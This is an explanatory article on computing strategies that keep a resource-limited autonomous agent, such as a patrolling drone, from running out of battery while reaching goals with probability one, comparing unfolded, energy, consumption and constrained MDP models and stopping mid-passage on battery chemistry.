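# Guaranteeing with probability one that an autonomous agent reaches its goals without running out of resources

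## What the guarantee promises

Strategy synthesis means automatically computing a rule for choosing actions from a mathematical model, with a proof that the rule meets a stated requirement. It belongs to formal methods, the part of computer science in which people prove properties of a system instead of testing for them. One branch deals with agents that have a limited supply of a resource, such as the battery charge of a drone, planetary rover or electric car. The agent has to recharge, and its actions do not always turn out as planned. The rule must ensure that the battery never runs out, whichever way the uncertain actions turn out, and that the agent reaches its goal with probability one.

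*Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes* (Blahoudek, Brázdil, Petr Novotný, Melkior Ornik, Pranay Thangeda and Ufuk Topcu, 2020) introduced the model at the centre of this work. It added chance to the consumption games that *Efficient Controller Synthesis for Consumption Games with Multiple Resource Types* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2012) had defined for two opposing players.

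### States, strategies and runs

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. For every state s and action a, it gives the probability of moving to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

A strategy, which many papers call a policy or a controller, is a rule that picks the next action from what has happened so far. A memoryless strategy uses only the current state. Once the strategy is fixed, the only remaining uncertainty is chance. A run is one infinite sequence of states and actions that the strategy can produce, and a history is a finite beginning of a run. Runs are infinite because the model sets no end time, even though a real drone would eventually stop flying.

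The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For example, a history whose three steps have probabilities 1/2, 1 and 1/2 has probability 1/4. A standard theorem of measure theory extends these probabilities to sets of infinite runs, such as the set of all runs that ever visit a certain place.

The mission defines some states as targets. A reachability objective requires the agent to visit a target at least once, as in a delivery, while a Büchi objective requires it to visit some target infinitely often, as in a patrol. The Büchi objective is named after Julius Richard Büchi, who in 1962 used the same condition to define machines that read infinite inputs.

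### Surely, almost surely, with positive probability

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it comes up heads. The chance that the first n tosses are all tails is 1/2ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows, so heads comes up with probability one, or almost surely. It does not come up surely, because an endless sequence of tails is possible, although its probability is zero. If the person gives up after three tosses, heads comes up with probability 7/8, which is positive but less than one.

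The same distinctions apply to strategies:

- A strategy meets an objective surely if every run it can produce meets the objective.
- It meets the objective almost surely if the runs that do so have total probability one. Exceptions may exist, but their total probability is zero.
- It meets the objective with positive probability if that total is above zero.

*Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026) describes the sure case in another way, by ignoring the probabilities and treating the environment as an adversary who picks the outcomes. *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (Doyen and Guha, 2026) gives an engineering counterpart of the coin, in which a network loses each message with probability p and the sender repeats the message until it arrives. The first k attempts all fail with probability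 pᵏ, so delivery is almost sure but not sure.

The argument requires the chance of success on each try to stay above some fixed positive number. If the chance of heads were 1/4 on the first toss, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, the probability of never seeing heads would be one half, even with infinitely many tosses. A finite MDP has finitely many transition probabilities, and they do not change with time, so there is a smallest positive one. If every try succeeds with probability at least p > 0, then m tries in a row fail with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ, which tends to zero as m grows.

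Winning with probability one also differs from winning with probability arbitrarily close to one. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a pack of 52 cards from which one card is missing. A player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as she wants before she names the missing card. If she waits until she has seen 51 different cards, she wins with probability one. In a second version, the pack is complete but contains one card twice, and she must name the duplicate. The best she can do is count for a long time and name the most frequent card, but however long she counts, some chance of error remains. This happens because information is hidden from her. In an ordinary MDP, where the agent sees its state, if a reachability or Büchi objective can be achieved with every probability below one,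 some strategy achieves it with probability one.

Test runs alone cannot establish an almost-sure guarantee. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) shows this with a three-state model in which the agent waits in one state and moves to the target with a small probability ε at each step. Until a tester sees that move, they cannot distinguish this system from one where the target is unreachable. By the paper's bound, a 95% chance of a correct certificate requires about 3,000 samples if ε is one in a thousand, and about three million if it is one in a million. A tester who knows nothing about ε cannot choose a sufficient number of samples in advance. The guarantee therefore requires a proof about a known model, or at least some knowledge of how small the system's probabilities can be.

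### Adding a battery

A consumption MDP is an MDP with a capacity, a cost for every action in every state, and a set of reload states. Costs and capacity are whole numbers, and no cost is negative. Suppose the agent is in state s with resource level ℓ and takes an action of cost c.

- If s is not a reload state and c is at most ℓ, the new level is ℓ − c.
- If s is a reload state and c is at most the capacity, the new level is the capacity minus c, whatever ℓ was.
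- In all other cases the agent has run out, and no later reload brings it back.

The refill thus takes effect as the agent leaves the reload state, and an agent may arrive there with exactly 0. A run is safe if the level never falls below zero, even if the agent fails in another way, such as a drone hitting a wall. Blahoudek and colleagues also assume that every loop of moves uses some of the resource, which they consider natural because even idling usually consumes power. Charging to full in one step is also a simplification, and other models of the resource do not assume it.

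The patrol example adapts a small model from the 2020 paper and its extended version, *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints* (Blahoudek, Novotný and colleagues, 2021). A drone with a capacity of 20 units patrols between a charger r and a target t, which also has a charger. A junction s lies between them. From s the drone can try the direct route to t, but half of the time it ends up at u instead and has to return to s through v.

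| From | Move | Cost | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| r (charger) | go to the junction | 1 | s |
| s (junction) | return | 2 | r |
| s (junction) | attempt | 5 | t or u, probability 1/2 each |
| u (detour) | continue | 1 | v |
| v (detour) | continue | 2 | s |
| t (target and charger) | leave | 1 | s |

The amount of resource used in leaving t is an illustrative choice. One sentence in the 2021 paper gives the outcomes of the attempt as u and v. That must be a slip, since the paper then describes a lucky attempt as leading directly to t.

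If a drone always returns to r from s and starts at s with 2 units, its levels are 2, 0, 19, 17, 19, 17 and so on. Every run is safe, but the drone never reaches the target.

A drone that always makes the attempt has the opposite problem, because it risks running out of energy. Suppose it starts at s with a full battery and the first attempt fails. It has 15 units at u, 14 at v and 12 back at s. If the second attempt also fails, the levels are 7, 6 and 4, and the third attempt, which costs 5, exhausts the battery. Two failures in a row have probability 1/4, so the chance of running out before the first visit to t is 1/4. Recharging at t does not remove the risk, because the drone returns to s with 19 units and two failures bring it down to 3. Each round between visits to t therefore carries the same risk of 1/4, and the chance of surviving m rounds is (3/4)ᵐ. By the coin argument, a drone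 that patrols this way forever runs out almost surely.

### The two-part promise

Given a consumption MDP, a starting level and a set of targets, Blahoudek and colleagues asked in 2020 whether some strategy achieves both of the following, and how to compute one if so:

1. On every run, the resource level stays at or above zero.
2. With probability one, the agent visits a target infinitely often.

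The 2021 paper adds the version that requires only one visit. The two simple strategies for the drone each fail a different part of this guarantee. A strategy that depends on the battery level can satisfy both parts.

The first part of the guarantee is stated for every run and the second with probability one, but for exhaustion these conditions are equivalent. An agent that runs out of resources does so after finitely many steps. The probability of the history up to that point is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive (1/2 × 1/2 in the patrol example). Exhaustion therefore has positive probability if even one possible run ends in it. Chatterjee and colleagues give the same argument for any objective that consists of never entering a bad state.

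The argument fails for the target, because no finite history proves that the agent will never reach it. If each uncertain step goes badly with probability 1/2, for example, the probability of endless bad luck is a product of infinitely many factors of 1/2, which is zero. Researchers can therefore require the agent to reach the target with probability one even where reaching it on every run is impossible to guarantee.

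Doyen and Guha place such mixed requirements in a wider programme called synthesis beyond the worst case, which combines a requirement that must hold surely with one that need only hold almost surely. Some of these combinations require the agent to remember an unbounded amount about the past, even in an MDP. The battery promise avoids this problem because its sure requirement is equivalent to a probability-one statement. Two events of probability one also occur together with probability one, so the whole promise amounts to a single almost-sure requirement. The agent has to track little beyond its resource level.

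### Chance is not an adversary

If an opponent rather than chance decided where each attempt from s ends, it could choose u every time. The drone could still keep its battery from running out by returning to r, but no strategy would get it to t. When chance decides, a drone that makes the attempt only with enough charge to survive a failure has a one-half chance of succeeding each time, regardless of earlier failures, and it can keep trying forever. Blahoudek and colleagues use this contrast to explain why a consumption MDP needs different methods from a consumption game. Planning against chance is equivalent to planning against an opponent for keeping the battery from running out, but not for reaching the target.

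The exact probabilities do not matter to either half of the guarantee. If the drone's chance of success drops from 1/2 to 1/100, the same strategies still satisfy the guarantee, although the drone may take much longer to succeed, since a hundred failures in a row now have a probability of about 37%. This suggests that a list of possible outcomes could replace the probabilities. In *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*, Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015) warn against also letting an adversary choose from that list, as planning researchers do when they look for plans that succeed under every outcome.

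An adversary does fit if it is restricted to be fair, meaning that if the agent takes the same action in the same state infinitely often, every possible outcome occurs infinitely often. For reachability goals, planning against a fair adversary has the same solutions as planning against chance, according to *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019). The fair adversary is perhaps the best short description of what the second half of the promise assumes about the world, which is that every possible outcome eventually occurs if the agent keeps trying.

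### The test without a battery

If the battery is ignored, a classical test for almost-sure Büchi objectives applies, restated in *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (van der Vegt, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025). A state is winning if, under some memoryless strategy, a target remains reachable from every state the strategy can lead to. The test depends only on which moves are possible, so a computer can run it on a graph.

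The guarantee that the agent keeps reaching targets holds exactly when a target is reachable from every state the agent can get to under the strategy. Let the MDP have n states, and let p be the smallest probability of any move that can happen under the strategy. If a target is always reachable, some path of at most n steps leads to one, and the agent follows that path with probability at least pⁿ. The probability that the agent misses the target in all of m successive blocks of n steps is therefore at most (1 − pⁿ)ᵐ, which tends to zero as m grows. The same argument applies again after each visit. If the agent can instead get to a state from which no target is reachable, it does so after finitely many steps and hence with positive probability, so the guarantee fails.

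The classical algorithm for finding the winning states starts with every state as a candidate. It keeps a state if the agent can reach a target from it, and continue in the same way after the visit, using only actions whose possible outcomes are all candidates. It removes the other states and repeats the check on the remaining candidates until it has none left to remove.

On the patrol example without its battery, the strategy of always making the attempt passes, because it can lead to s, t, u and v, and t is reachable from each of them. Always returning fails because it leads only to r and s and never reaches t. For the reachability version, Akshay and colleagues use a numerical certificate called a ranking supermartingale. It assigns each state a non-negative number that falls on average by at least some fixed amount with every step outside the target. Since the number is never negative,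 it cannot keep falling on average for ever, so the agent reaches the target almost surely. For the drone that always makes the attempt, one valid assignment is 0 at t, 4 at s, 5 at r and v, and 6 at u. From s the next number is 0 or 6 with equal probability, which averages 3, one less than 4. Every move from r, u or v lowers the number by exactly one.

Yet this strategy empties the battery before the first visit with probability 1/4. Both checks use only the drone's location. At s, 12 units are enough for a failed attempt and the return to r, but 4 units are not enough even for the attempt.

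## Choosing how to represent the resource

Researchers mainly use four models for agents with a limited resource. The models differ in the kinds of battery they can describe, what they guarantee, and how fast the computing time grows.

The usual standard for an efficient algorithm is that it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input in digits. A capacity of 1,000,000 has only seven digits, but it allows 1,000,001 battery levels. An algorithm that works through the levels one by one can therefore take time exponential in the length of its input.

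### One state for every battery level

The most direct method is to unfold the MDP, making each pair of place and battery level a separate state. In the patrol example, (s, 12) means the drone is at the junction with 12 units. From there the attempt leads to (t, 7) or (u, 7) with probability 1/2 each, and (u, 7) leads on to (v, 6) and (s, 4). An attempt from (s, 4) leads to an extra state for an exhausted battery, which the drone can never leave. With 5 places and 21 levels, the unfolded MDP has 105 pairs plus this extra state.

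The result is an ordinary MDP, so the classical test for almost-sure Büchi objectives applies unchanged, and a memoryless strategy is enough. A failed attempt at the direct route uses 5 + 1 + 2 = 8 units and the return to r uses another 2, so the drone can safely try that route with at least 10 units and should otherwise go back to the charger. This rule depends on both location and battery level in the original model, but it assigns one action to each state of the unfolded MDP because those states include the battery level.

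This makes unfolding the most flexible choice. The result can be analysed with any model checker for MDPs, which is a program that checks whether a model meets a requirement. An engineer can also describe almost any battery this way, such as one that charges more slowly when it is nearly full. Unfolding also helps with numerical questions, such as how many steps a strategy needs on average. Blahoudek and colleagues knew of no polynomial algorithm in 2021 that answers such questions directly on a consumption MDP.

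The drawback is that the unfolded MDP can become large. If engineers measure the drone's battery in hundredths of a unit, the capacity becomes 2,000 and the unfolded MDP grows from 106 states to 10,006. Each further decimal place multiplies the number of states by about ten, although it adds only one digit to each number in the original model. A second resource multiplies the states again. With two resources of 21 levels each, the five places in the patrol example give 2,205 combinations of place and resource levels.

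### Energy MDPs and partial recharging

An energy MDP tracks the resource level with a counter that is separate from the states. Each action changes the counter by an integer, which is negative if the action uses energy and positive if it adds energy. The agent must keep the counter from falling below zero. In the basic version the counter has no upper limit, so an engineer modeling a battery with limited capacity has to add one.

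The advantage of this model is that it can represent partial recharging. Suppose the charger at r adds 4 units per visit instead of filling the battery. A round trip from s to r uses 2 + 1 = 3 units, so the drone gains 1 unit each time. If it starts at s with 2 units, it needs eight round trips to collect the 10 units for an attempt. If the charger adds only 3 units, the drone returns to s with the same charge each time, so it can stay safe forever but never collects enough for an attempt. If the charger adds 2 units, the drone returns to s with 1 unit and can no longer reach the charger.

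Each case depends on whether the total over a loop is positive, zero or negative. The same is true of a mean-payoff game, in which two players move a token along the arrows of a finite graph forever. Every arrow has an integer weight, and every point belongs to one of the players, who chooses the next arrow whenever the token is there. One player tries to maximize the long-run average of the weights, and the other tries to minimize it.

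Ohlmann (2026) explains the link to energy in *A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games*. Both players can play optimally without memory, by always choosing the same arrow at a given point. Let n be the number of points and W the largest weight, ignoring signs.

- Suppose the high player has a memoryless strategy that guarantees an average of at least zero. Then every loop that the opponent can lead her through has a total of at least zero. Apart from such loops, any path contains at most n − 1 arrows, so she never falls more than (n − 1)W below her starting level. With that much energy at the start, she never runs out.
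- Suppose instead that the opponent can force an average below zero. Then he can force her through loops that each cost at least one unit, and any finite supply eventually runs out.

An algorithm that determines whether the high player can stay above zero with some starting supply therefore also determines whether she can secure an average of at least zero.

The difficulty carries over from games to MDPs because, when the aim is to keep the battery from running out, planning against chance is equivalent to planning against an opponent. An efficient algorithm for energy MDPs would therefore also solve mean-payoff games efficiently. Blahoudek and colleagues credit this step to Chatterjee and Doyen, whose *Energy and mean-payoff parity Markov decision processes* (2011) covers energy MDPs with almost-sure Büchi and parity objectives.

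A parity objective gives every state a number and requires the lowest number that occurs infinitely often to be even. The Büchi objective is the special case in which targets are numbered 0 and all other states are numbered 1.

### How hard mean-payoff games are

Mean-payoff games are unusual among computational problems because there is a short proof, which a computer can check quickly, of whether a player can secure an average of at least zero. If she can, the proof is her memoryless strategy, and if she can't, it is her opponent's. Problems with short proofs for both answers, which belong to both NP and coNP, often turn out to have polynomial algorithms. Researchers have been looking for one for mean-payoff games for decades.

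In March 2026 Ohlmann summarized the known running times. For a game with n points, m arrows and largest weight W, one algorithm takes time of order nmW log W, which is fast when the weights are small but exponential in the number of digits of W. Another takes time of order m · 2^(n/2) · log W, which depends little on the weights but grows exponentially with the number of points. A randomized algorithm is faster on large graphs, with a running time of 2 raised to a power of order √(n log n). Loff and Skomra have an algorithm that runs in polynomial time on typical games, but not on all games. Ohlmann knew of no deterministic algorithm with a subexponential bound. He considers his new algorithm a candidate but has not proved the bound.

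A polynomial-time algorithm for parity games would still leave open whether mean-payoff games can be solved in polynomial time, because the standard translation turns parity games into mean-payoff games and not the other way round. In November 2025, *Attractors Is All You Need* (van der Heijden, 2025) put forward such an algorithm for parity games, with a running time of order n²(n + m). The best earlier algorithms, which date from 2017 onwards, were quasipolynomial, or slightly slower than polynomial.

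The other development is in linear programming, the problem of maximising a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. *Strategy Improvement, the Simplex Algorithm and Lopsidedness* (2025) cites a reduction that turns both parity games and mean-payoff games into linear programs. In November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The number of arithmetic steps in such an algorithm depends on how many variables and inequalities there are, but not on how many digits the numbers have. OpenAI's algorithm solves one of "the two big open problems in optimization", as Huiberts calls them in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*.

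For mean-payoff games, the new algorithm is still not guaranteed to run in polynomial time, because the reduction roughly turns weights into exponents. A weight of 1,000,000, which has 7 digits, becomes something like 2^1,000,000, which has about 301,000. The algorithm needs only polynomially many arithmetic steps on the resulting program, but each step may involve numbers of exponential length.

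OpenAI's other result makes another approach, the simplex method, less promising. This method solves linear programs by walking from corner to corner along the edges of a polyhedron, and it is closely related to strategy improvement, a family of algorithms for these games. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that the conjecture, which held that a short path along the edges always exists, is false. No version of the simplex method can therefore be fast on every linear program from every starting corner, though the programs that come from games might still have short paths.

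None of these results gives a polynomial algorithm for mean-payoff games, so none gives one for energy MDPs. This matters less to engineers when W is small. If a battery holds 2,000 units but no step uses or adds more than 50, W is only 50, and the bound of nmW log W is manageable for deciding whether the charge can stay above zero. It becomes a serious problem when the model needs very fine units or contains both very large and very small amounts.

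### Full reloads only

A consumption MDP avoids the difficulty by not allowing partial recharging. The consumption games of 2012 also ruled it out, but they allowed several types of resource, while the 2020 paper kept only one. Blahoudek and colleagues argue that ruling out partial recharging is often realistic, since an electric vehicle typically stays plugged in until it has finished charging.

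In return, their algorithm runs in polynomial time even when the input gives the capacity in digits. Adding a decimal place to every number in the patrol example makes the numbers longer but leaves the model with five states.

Consumption MDPs differ from the energy model in how loops affect the resource level. In a consumption MDP, the level can only fall between two visits to a charger, so a loop without a charger wastes energy and the agent never needs one to get somewhere. Returning to the same charger before reaching the target doesn't help either, because the battery was already full when the agent last left. An algorithm therefore has to consider only fairly short paths to determine whether a target is within reach. In the energy model, a loop may add energy, and the agent may have to repeat it. The drone with the slow charger needed eight round trips. If an attempt required a million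 units more than the drone had and each trip gained one, it would need a million trips.

The strategies are also compact. At s, the drone returns if it has 0 to 9 units and makes the attempt if it has 10 to 20, so a single threshold is enough. A table for the unfolded MDP would list all 21 levels separately.

Requiring every reload to be full is a mild restriction if a charger can fill the battery given enough time. Waiting for a full battery takes longer but preserves the guarantee, because a strategy that works from some battery level also works from any higher level, where the agent can ignore the surplus. The model fits badly where the agent cannot wait for a full battery, such as a car that recovers some energy by braking, a rover that collects a little sunlight as it drives, or a charging station with a time limit. Leaving such gains out of the model still gives a valid guarantee, since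 the real agent would always have at least as much energy as the model assumes, but some achievable missions would look impossible.

### A budget for the average

In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises some reward, or the probability of success, while keeping its expected use of the resource within a budget. Individual runs can still exceed that budget. Papers often shorten both "constrained MDP" and "consumption MDP" to CMDP, but the two models provide different guarantees.

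Suppose an agent has 10 units of a resource and no way to recharge. An action uses 20 units with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. If the agent takes this action, it has a one in ten chance of running out, even though the action uses only 0.1 × 20 = 2 units on average.

It can be much worse than that. An action that uses 11 units with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise uses exactly 10 on average, so it meets the budget but exhausts the battery in ten missions out of eleven.

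A stricter budget reduces the risk but does not remove it. If the average cost is μ, then by Markov's inequality the probability of a cost of c or more is at most μ/c. The average would have to be below 0.00002 units for this bound alone to keep the chance of using 20 or more units below one in a million. The bound stays above zero as long as the average is positive.

Constrained MDPs limit average consumption, so they suit resources for which the total over many missions matters, such as the electricity bill of a delivery fleet. One expensive trip does no harm if others are cheap. Linear programming solves the standard versions efficiently. A limit on the average is not enough for a battery that must last through each flight, because a single flight could still drain it.

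Blahoudek and colleagues mention related work on energy-utility quantiles, where the goal is to find the smallest total amount of a resource with which the agent can do well on some other objective. This approach has no recharging of the kind found in energy or consumption models, so it fits a single trip on one battery better than an endless patrol.

### Computing times

The polynomial bound for consumption MDPs concerns the worst case and very large inputs. Experiments must determine whether the special model is worth the extra effort on practical problems.

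*Fuel in Markov Decision Processes (FiMDP)* (Blahoudek, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail the tool the researchers built for this purpose, an open-source Python library that computes strategies for consumption MDPs and simulates them. FiMDP can read models written in PRISM and JANI, two common modelling languages. It can also unfold a consumption MDP into an ordinary one, so users can try both approaches on the same problem. It records the refill when the agent arrives at a charger, whereas the 2020 paper records it on departure, so the drone's level at r appears as 20 instead of 0. The levels elsewhere are the same.

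The tool can also divide targets among several identical vehicles to minimize the battery capacity each one needs. In a test with three vehicles, seven targets and two charging places, the best division needed a capacity of 15 and left one vehicle idle. When every vehicle had to take some targets, the required capacity rose to 54.

The 2020 paper reports a test of a prototype on a map of Manhattan between 42nd and 116th Street. The states include street intersections, the actions are the permitted directions of travel, and the reload states are intersections near real fast-charging stations. Extra states on each stretch of road represent random energy use. The model has 7,378 states and 8,473 actions. The vehicle had to keep returning to a set of 100 randomly selected targets.

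Blahoudek and colleagues varied the capacity and averaged the computing time over at least five runs on a desktop computer. At a capacity of 95, the unfolded MDP had 527,475 states, about 71 times as many as the consumption MDP. Above that capacity, the computing time for the consumption MDP levelled off, while the unfolded MDP and its computing time kept growing.

In the comparison, the researchers timed only the search for maximal end components in the unfolded MDP. These are the largest regions where the agent can stay forever and move between all the states. A full solution must also find out how to reach a region that contains a target, so the measured times understate how long the unfolding approach takes. However, the researchers wrote their own program for the unfolded MDP, and a specialised tool might have been much faster.

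A second experiment tested the limits of the algorithm. It modelled a Mars rover with unlimited energy and a helicopter that recharges at the rover. On a grid with n cells along each side, each vehicle has n² possible positions, so the pair has n⁴. The largest model had 160,000 states, which corresponds to a 20 by 20 grid, and the computation took no more than seven minutes. The time grew roughly in proportion to the number of states. Keeping the battery level out of the states solves only part of the size problem, because a third vehicle on the same grid would multiply the number of states by 400.

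The 2021 papers compared FiMDP with a stronger competitor, Storm, an open-source model checker for probabilistic systems, written in C++ and designed for speed and low memory use. Blahoudek and colleagues ran both tools on 15 tasks for an underwater vehicle in uncertain currents. The vehicle can move weakly, which saves energy but may take it off course, or strongly, which is reliable but uses more energy. The grids had 10, 20 or 50 cells along each side, and each was tested with capacities of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 times that number. FiMDP worked on the consumption MDP and Storm on the unfolded one, and the researchers averaged ten runs per task.

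Storm was faster only on the small tasks. FiMDP was faster on the others, even though it is written in Python, which is usually much slower than Storm's C++. The likely reason, as the theory suggests, is that unfolding makes the model much larger. On the largest grid, the consumption MDP has about 2,500 states whatever the capacity, while unfolding it at a capacity of 500 gives up to 1.25 million pairs of cell and resource level.

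In the plots of the tool paper, the time axis ends at about 0.04 seconds for the smallest grid and about 15 seconds for the largest, so an engineer could use either tool for a one-off plan on a map of this size. The advantage of the consumption MDP matters when the capacity is much larger, or when the software has to compute many strategies, for example to compare battery sizes.

In the comparison, the formula that Blahoudek and colleagues gave to Storm is somewhat weaker than the Büchi objective. It requires that the vehicle can always still reach a target, and a charger from there. Suppose a vehicle can either wait at a charger for ever or travel through the only target to another charger, with no way back. The formula holds while the vehicle waits, because the target remains within reach, but no strategy visits the target more than once. On an open grid the vehicle can usually come back,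 so the difference probably has little effect on the times. Someone who copies the formula for another model should first check whether the vehicle can come back there too.

### Building a large model from parts

A consumption MDP does not help if the map has too many states. For ordinary MDPs, van der Vegt and colleagues developed a way to check an almost-sure Büchi objective without constructing the whole model. An engineer describes the system as parts with entrances and exits, and connects them in sequence, side by side or in loops.

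For example, a robot might deliver parcels in a tower where each floor is a part with two exits, a lift and a staircase. On a single floor, we require only that the robot does not get stuck, meaning that from every place it can get to, it can still reach an exit or a target. Asking whether it succeeds for ever makes little sense there, because it may leave the floor. To analyse the rest of the building, we need to know only which exits such a strategy may lead to and whether it can pass a target on the way. Two exits give four possible sets of exits, each with or without a target, which makes eight combinations. A robot with no exit and no target would be stuck, so at most seven combinations remain.

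The paper proves that these facts are sufficient and gives two algorithms. One computes every possible combination for every part and then joins the results. Its running time is polynomial in the number of parts but exponential in the number of exits. The other adapts the classical Büchi algorithm to use entrances instead of states. For each entrance that is still a candidate, it considers only the combination with the most exits that lead only to candidates.

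One combination per entrance is enough because two strategies that avoid getting stuck can be merged into one that chooses between them at random and can use all the exits of both. This second algorithm runs in polynomial time. It can reuse earlier results if many parts are identical, such as forty floors with the same plan. Both algorithms come with proofs but no timing experiments.

Applying the method to a battery would take further work. A robot that enters a floor with 12 units is in a different situation from one that enters with 13, so a direct approach would unfold every part and count each doorway once per battery level. With a capacity of 20, one doorway becomes 21 exits. The polynomial algorithm does not have to list the 2²¹ (about two million) possible sets of these exits, but the number of entrances and exits would still grow with the capacity. A version that handled intervals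 of battery levels, as the strategies for consumption MDPs do, might avoid this.

### Which model to choose

The choice depends mainly on how the charger works and how finely an engineer needs to measure the battery. The patrol example has chargers that fill the battery and a requirement that covers every run, so a consumption MDP suits it.

| Model | Recharging | Computing time | Suitable when |
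|---|---|---|---|
| Unfolded MDP | Any rule based on the current level | Grows with the capacity, so exponential in its digits | The capacity is small, or probabilities and averages matter |
| Energy MDP | Partial | At least as hard as mean-payoff games | The agent gains energy in small amounts that the plan cannot ignore |
| Consumption MDP | Full only | Polynomial, even in the digits of the capacity | Chargers can fill the battery and the capacity is large |
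| Constrained MDP | Usually none | Polynomial for the standard versions | Only the average use matters and running over does no harm |

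## Building the model and stating the mission

The guarantee applies to a real drone only as far as the model matches the drone and its surroundings. Some mismatches are harmless and others void the guarantee, so an engineer building a consumption MDP needs to know which way to err at each step.

### From a map to states and actions

The engineer first divides the area into places, such as grid cells or street intersections, and makes each one a state. The state must also include anything else that affects the next move, because the possible outcomes in an MDP depend only on the current state and action. For example, an intersection with a gate that can be open or shut becomes two states.

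Large cells keep the model small but make its costs less precise. A vehicle at the far edge of a cell needs more energy to reach the next cell than one at the near edge, so the cost of a move has to cover the worst starting point.

The engineer then lists all the places where each action can end. For example, a weak move of the underwater vehicle can end in several cells.

### Rounding costs up and capacity down

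Costs and capacity are whole numbers in a consumption MDP, but measured values rarely are. Suppose the engineer measures these costs for the patrol drone:

| Move | Measured cost | Nearest whole number | Rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|
| r or t to the junction s | 1.4 | 1 | 2 |
| attempt from s | 5.4 | 5 | 6 |
| u to v | 1.4 | 1 | 2 |
| v to s | 2.4 | 2 | 3 |
| s back to r | 2.4 | 2 | 3 |

Rounding to the nearest whole number gives the patrol example, where the drone makes an attempt whenever its counter shows at least 10 units. Suppose the drone leaves r with a full battery of 20 and the first attempt fails. When it returns to s, the counter shows 11 but the battery holds only 9.4, so the drone tries again. If the second attempt also fails, the counter shows 3 and the battery holds 0.2. Returning to r takes 2.4, so the drone is stranded at the junction. Two failures in a row have probability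 1/4.

With energy use rounded up, a failed attempt and the return to r use 6 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 14 units. The drone arrives at s with 18 on its counter, makes one attempt, and returns to r if the attempt fails, because the counter then shows only 7. Every move takes at least as much from the counter as from the battery, so the battery always holds at least what the counter shows. The engineer rounds capacity down for the same reason, and a drone that reads a charge gauge instead of counting should round the reading down too.

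Safe rounding can make a feasible mission look impossible. With a capacity of 15, the real drone would arrive at s with 13.6 units, enough for the 11.6 that a failed attempt and the return use. In the rounded model, it arrives with 13 and needs 14. Measuring in tenths of a unit solves this, since the drone then arrives with 136 and needs 116. This extra precision adds little computation in a consumption MDP.

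### Random consumption

Each action in a given state has one fixed cost, but a car uses more energy on the same road in heavy traffic than in light traffic. For their Manhattan model, Blahoudek and colleagues reduced the energy use on each stretch of road to three possible values and added an intermediate state for each. A road from A to B that costs 2, 3 or 5 units could look like this:

```
                0.3 --> x1 -- cost 2 --> B
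A -- cost 0 --> 0.5 --> x2 -- cost 3 --> B
                0.2 --> x3 -- cost 5 --> B
```

Chance first picks x1, x2 or x3, and the only move from there has a fixed cost.

Assuming that every trip uses 5 units would be simpler and just as safe, but it can hide strategies that work. Suppose the car has a capacity of 14 and a charger at A, and the target, which has its own charger, lies 10 units beyond B. If every trip to B used 5 units, the car would always arrive there with 9, too few to reach the target. In the model with intermediate states, it arrives with 11 or 12 units with probability 0.8 and drives on to the target. Otherwise it arrives with 9, returns to A using at most 5 of them, and tries again. It therefore reaches the target almost surely.

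Each of the three values should be the top of the range it represents, and the highest has to cover the worst possible trip. No value can do this if energy use follows a normal distribution, which has no upper limit. The engineer then has to cut the distribution off somewhere, and the guarantee doesn't cover trips that use more energy than the cutoff.

### Loops that cost nothing

After assigning the costs, the engineer marks the reload states, where the agent can always fill its battery. The engineer then checks that every loop of moves uses some of the resource, as Blahoudek and colleagues assume.

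The proofs use this assumption to show that a safe run visits chargers infinitely often. In a model with n states, any n moves in a row contain a loop, which uses at least one unit. An agent with a capacity of 20 must therefore recharge or run out within 21n moves. After each visit to a charger, the strategy has at least some fixed chance of reaching a target, so the coin argument applies.

Suppose instead that the patrol drone could hover at s without using energy. Going back to r takes 2 units. After hovering, the drone still needs 2 units to go back, so hovering also requires 2 in total. A strategy that picks the action with the smallest requirement could choose either, and if it always hovers, the drone stays at s forever. Its battery never runs out, but it never recharges or makes another attempt.

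To check the condition, a computer deletes every move that consumes the resource and looks for a loop among the moves that remain. In the patrol example no moves remain, so it passes. The road with intermediate states also passes, because its first move consumes nothing but always leads to a move that does consume the resource. FiMDP uses a weaker condition that permits loops that consume nothing if they pass through a reload state, so a car may wait at a charger without consuming anything.

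Rounding up also helps here. If hovering consumes 0.4 units, rounding up gives 1, but rounding to the nearest whole number gives 0, which would create a loop in the model that consumes nothing, although real hovering does.

### What full, instant charging leaves out

In the model, charging takes no time, although a real car may need an hour to charge. This doesn't affect either half of the guarantee, because neither sets a deadline. An engineer who also cares about time can add a chain of waiting states before the reload state.

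Queues are a more serious problem. Suppose the drone has to hover in front of an occupied charger, which uses 1 unit of charge per step, and the charger becomes free with probability 1/2 at each step. However much charge the drone has, there is a positive probability that the wait will exhaust it, so a guarantee that covers every run cannot rely on this charger. If no wait lasts more than three steps, the drone can keep three extra units in reserve. If it can land and switch off while it waits, the engineer can treat the landing place as part of the charger.

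The model also leaves out partial charges, which need an energy MDP or an unfolded MDP, and the chemistry of the battery. A phone that has switched itself off with an empty battery often starts again after a few minutes. Hermanns, Krčál and Nies (2015), in *Recharging Probably Keeps Batteries Alive*, use this example to introduce the kinetic battery model, which divides the charge into two parts. A device can draw only on the available charge a. The bound charge b has to turn into available charge first, as if it flowed through a narrow pipe between two tanks. The equations are

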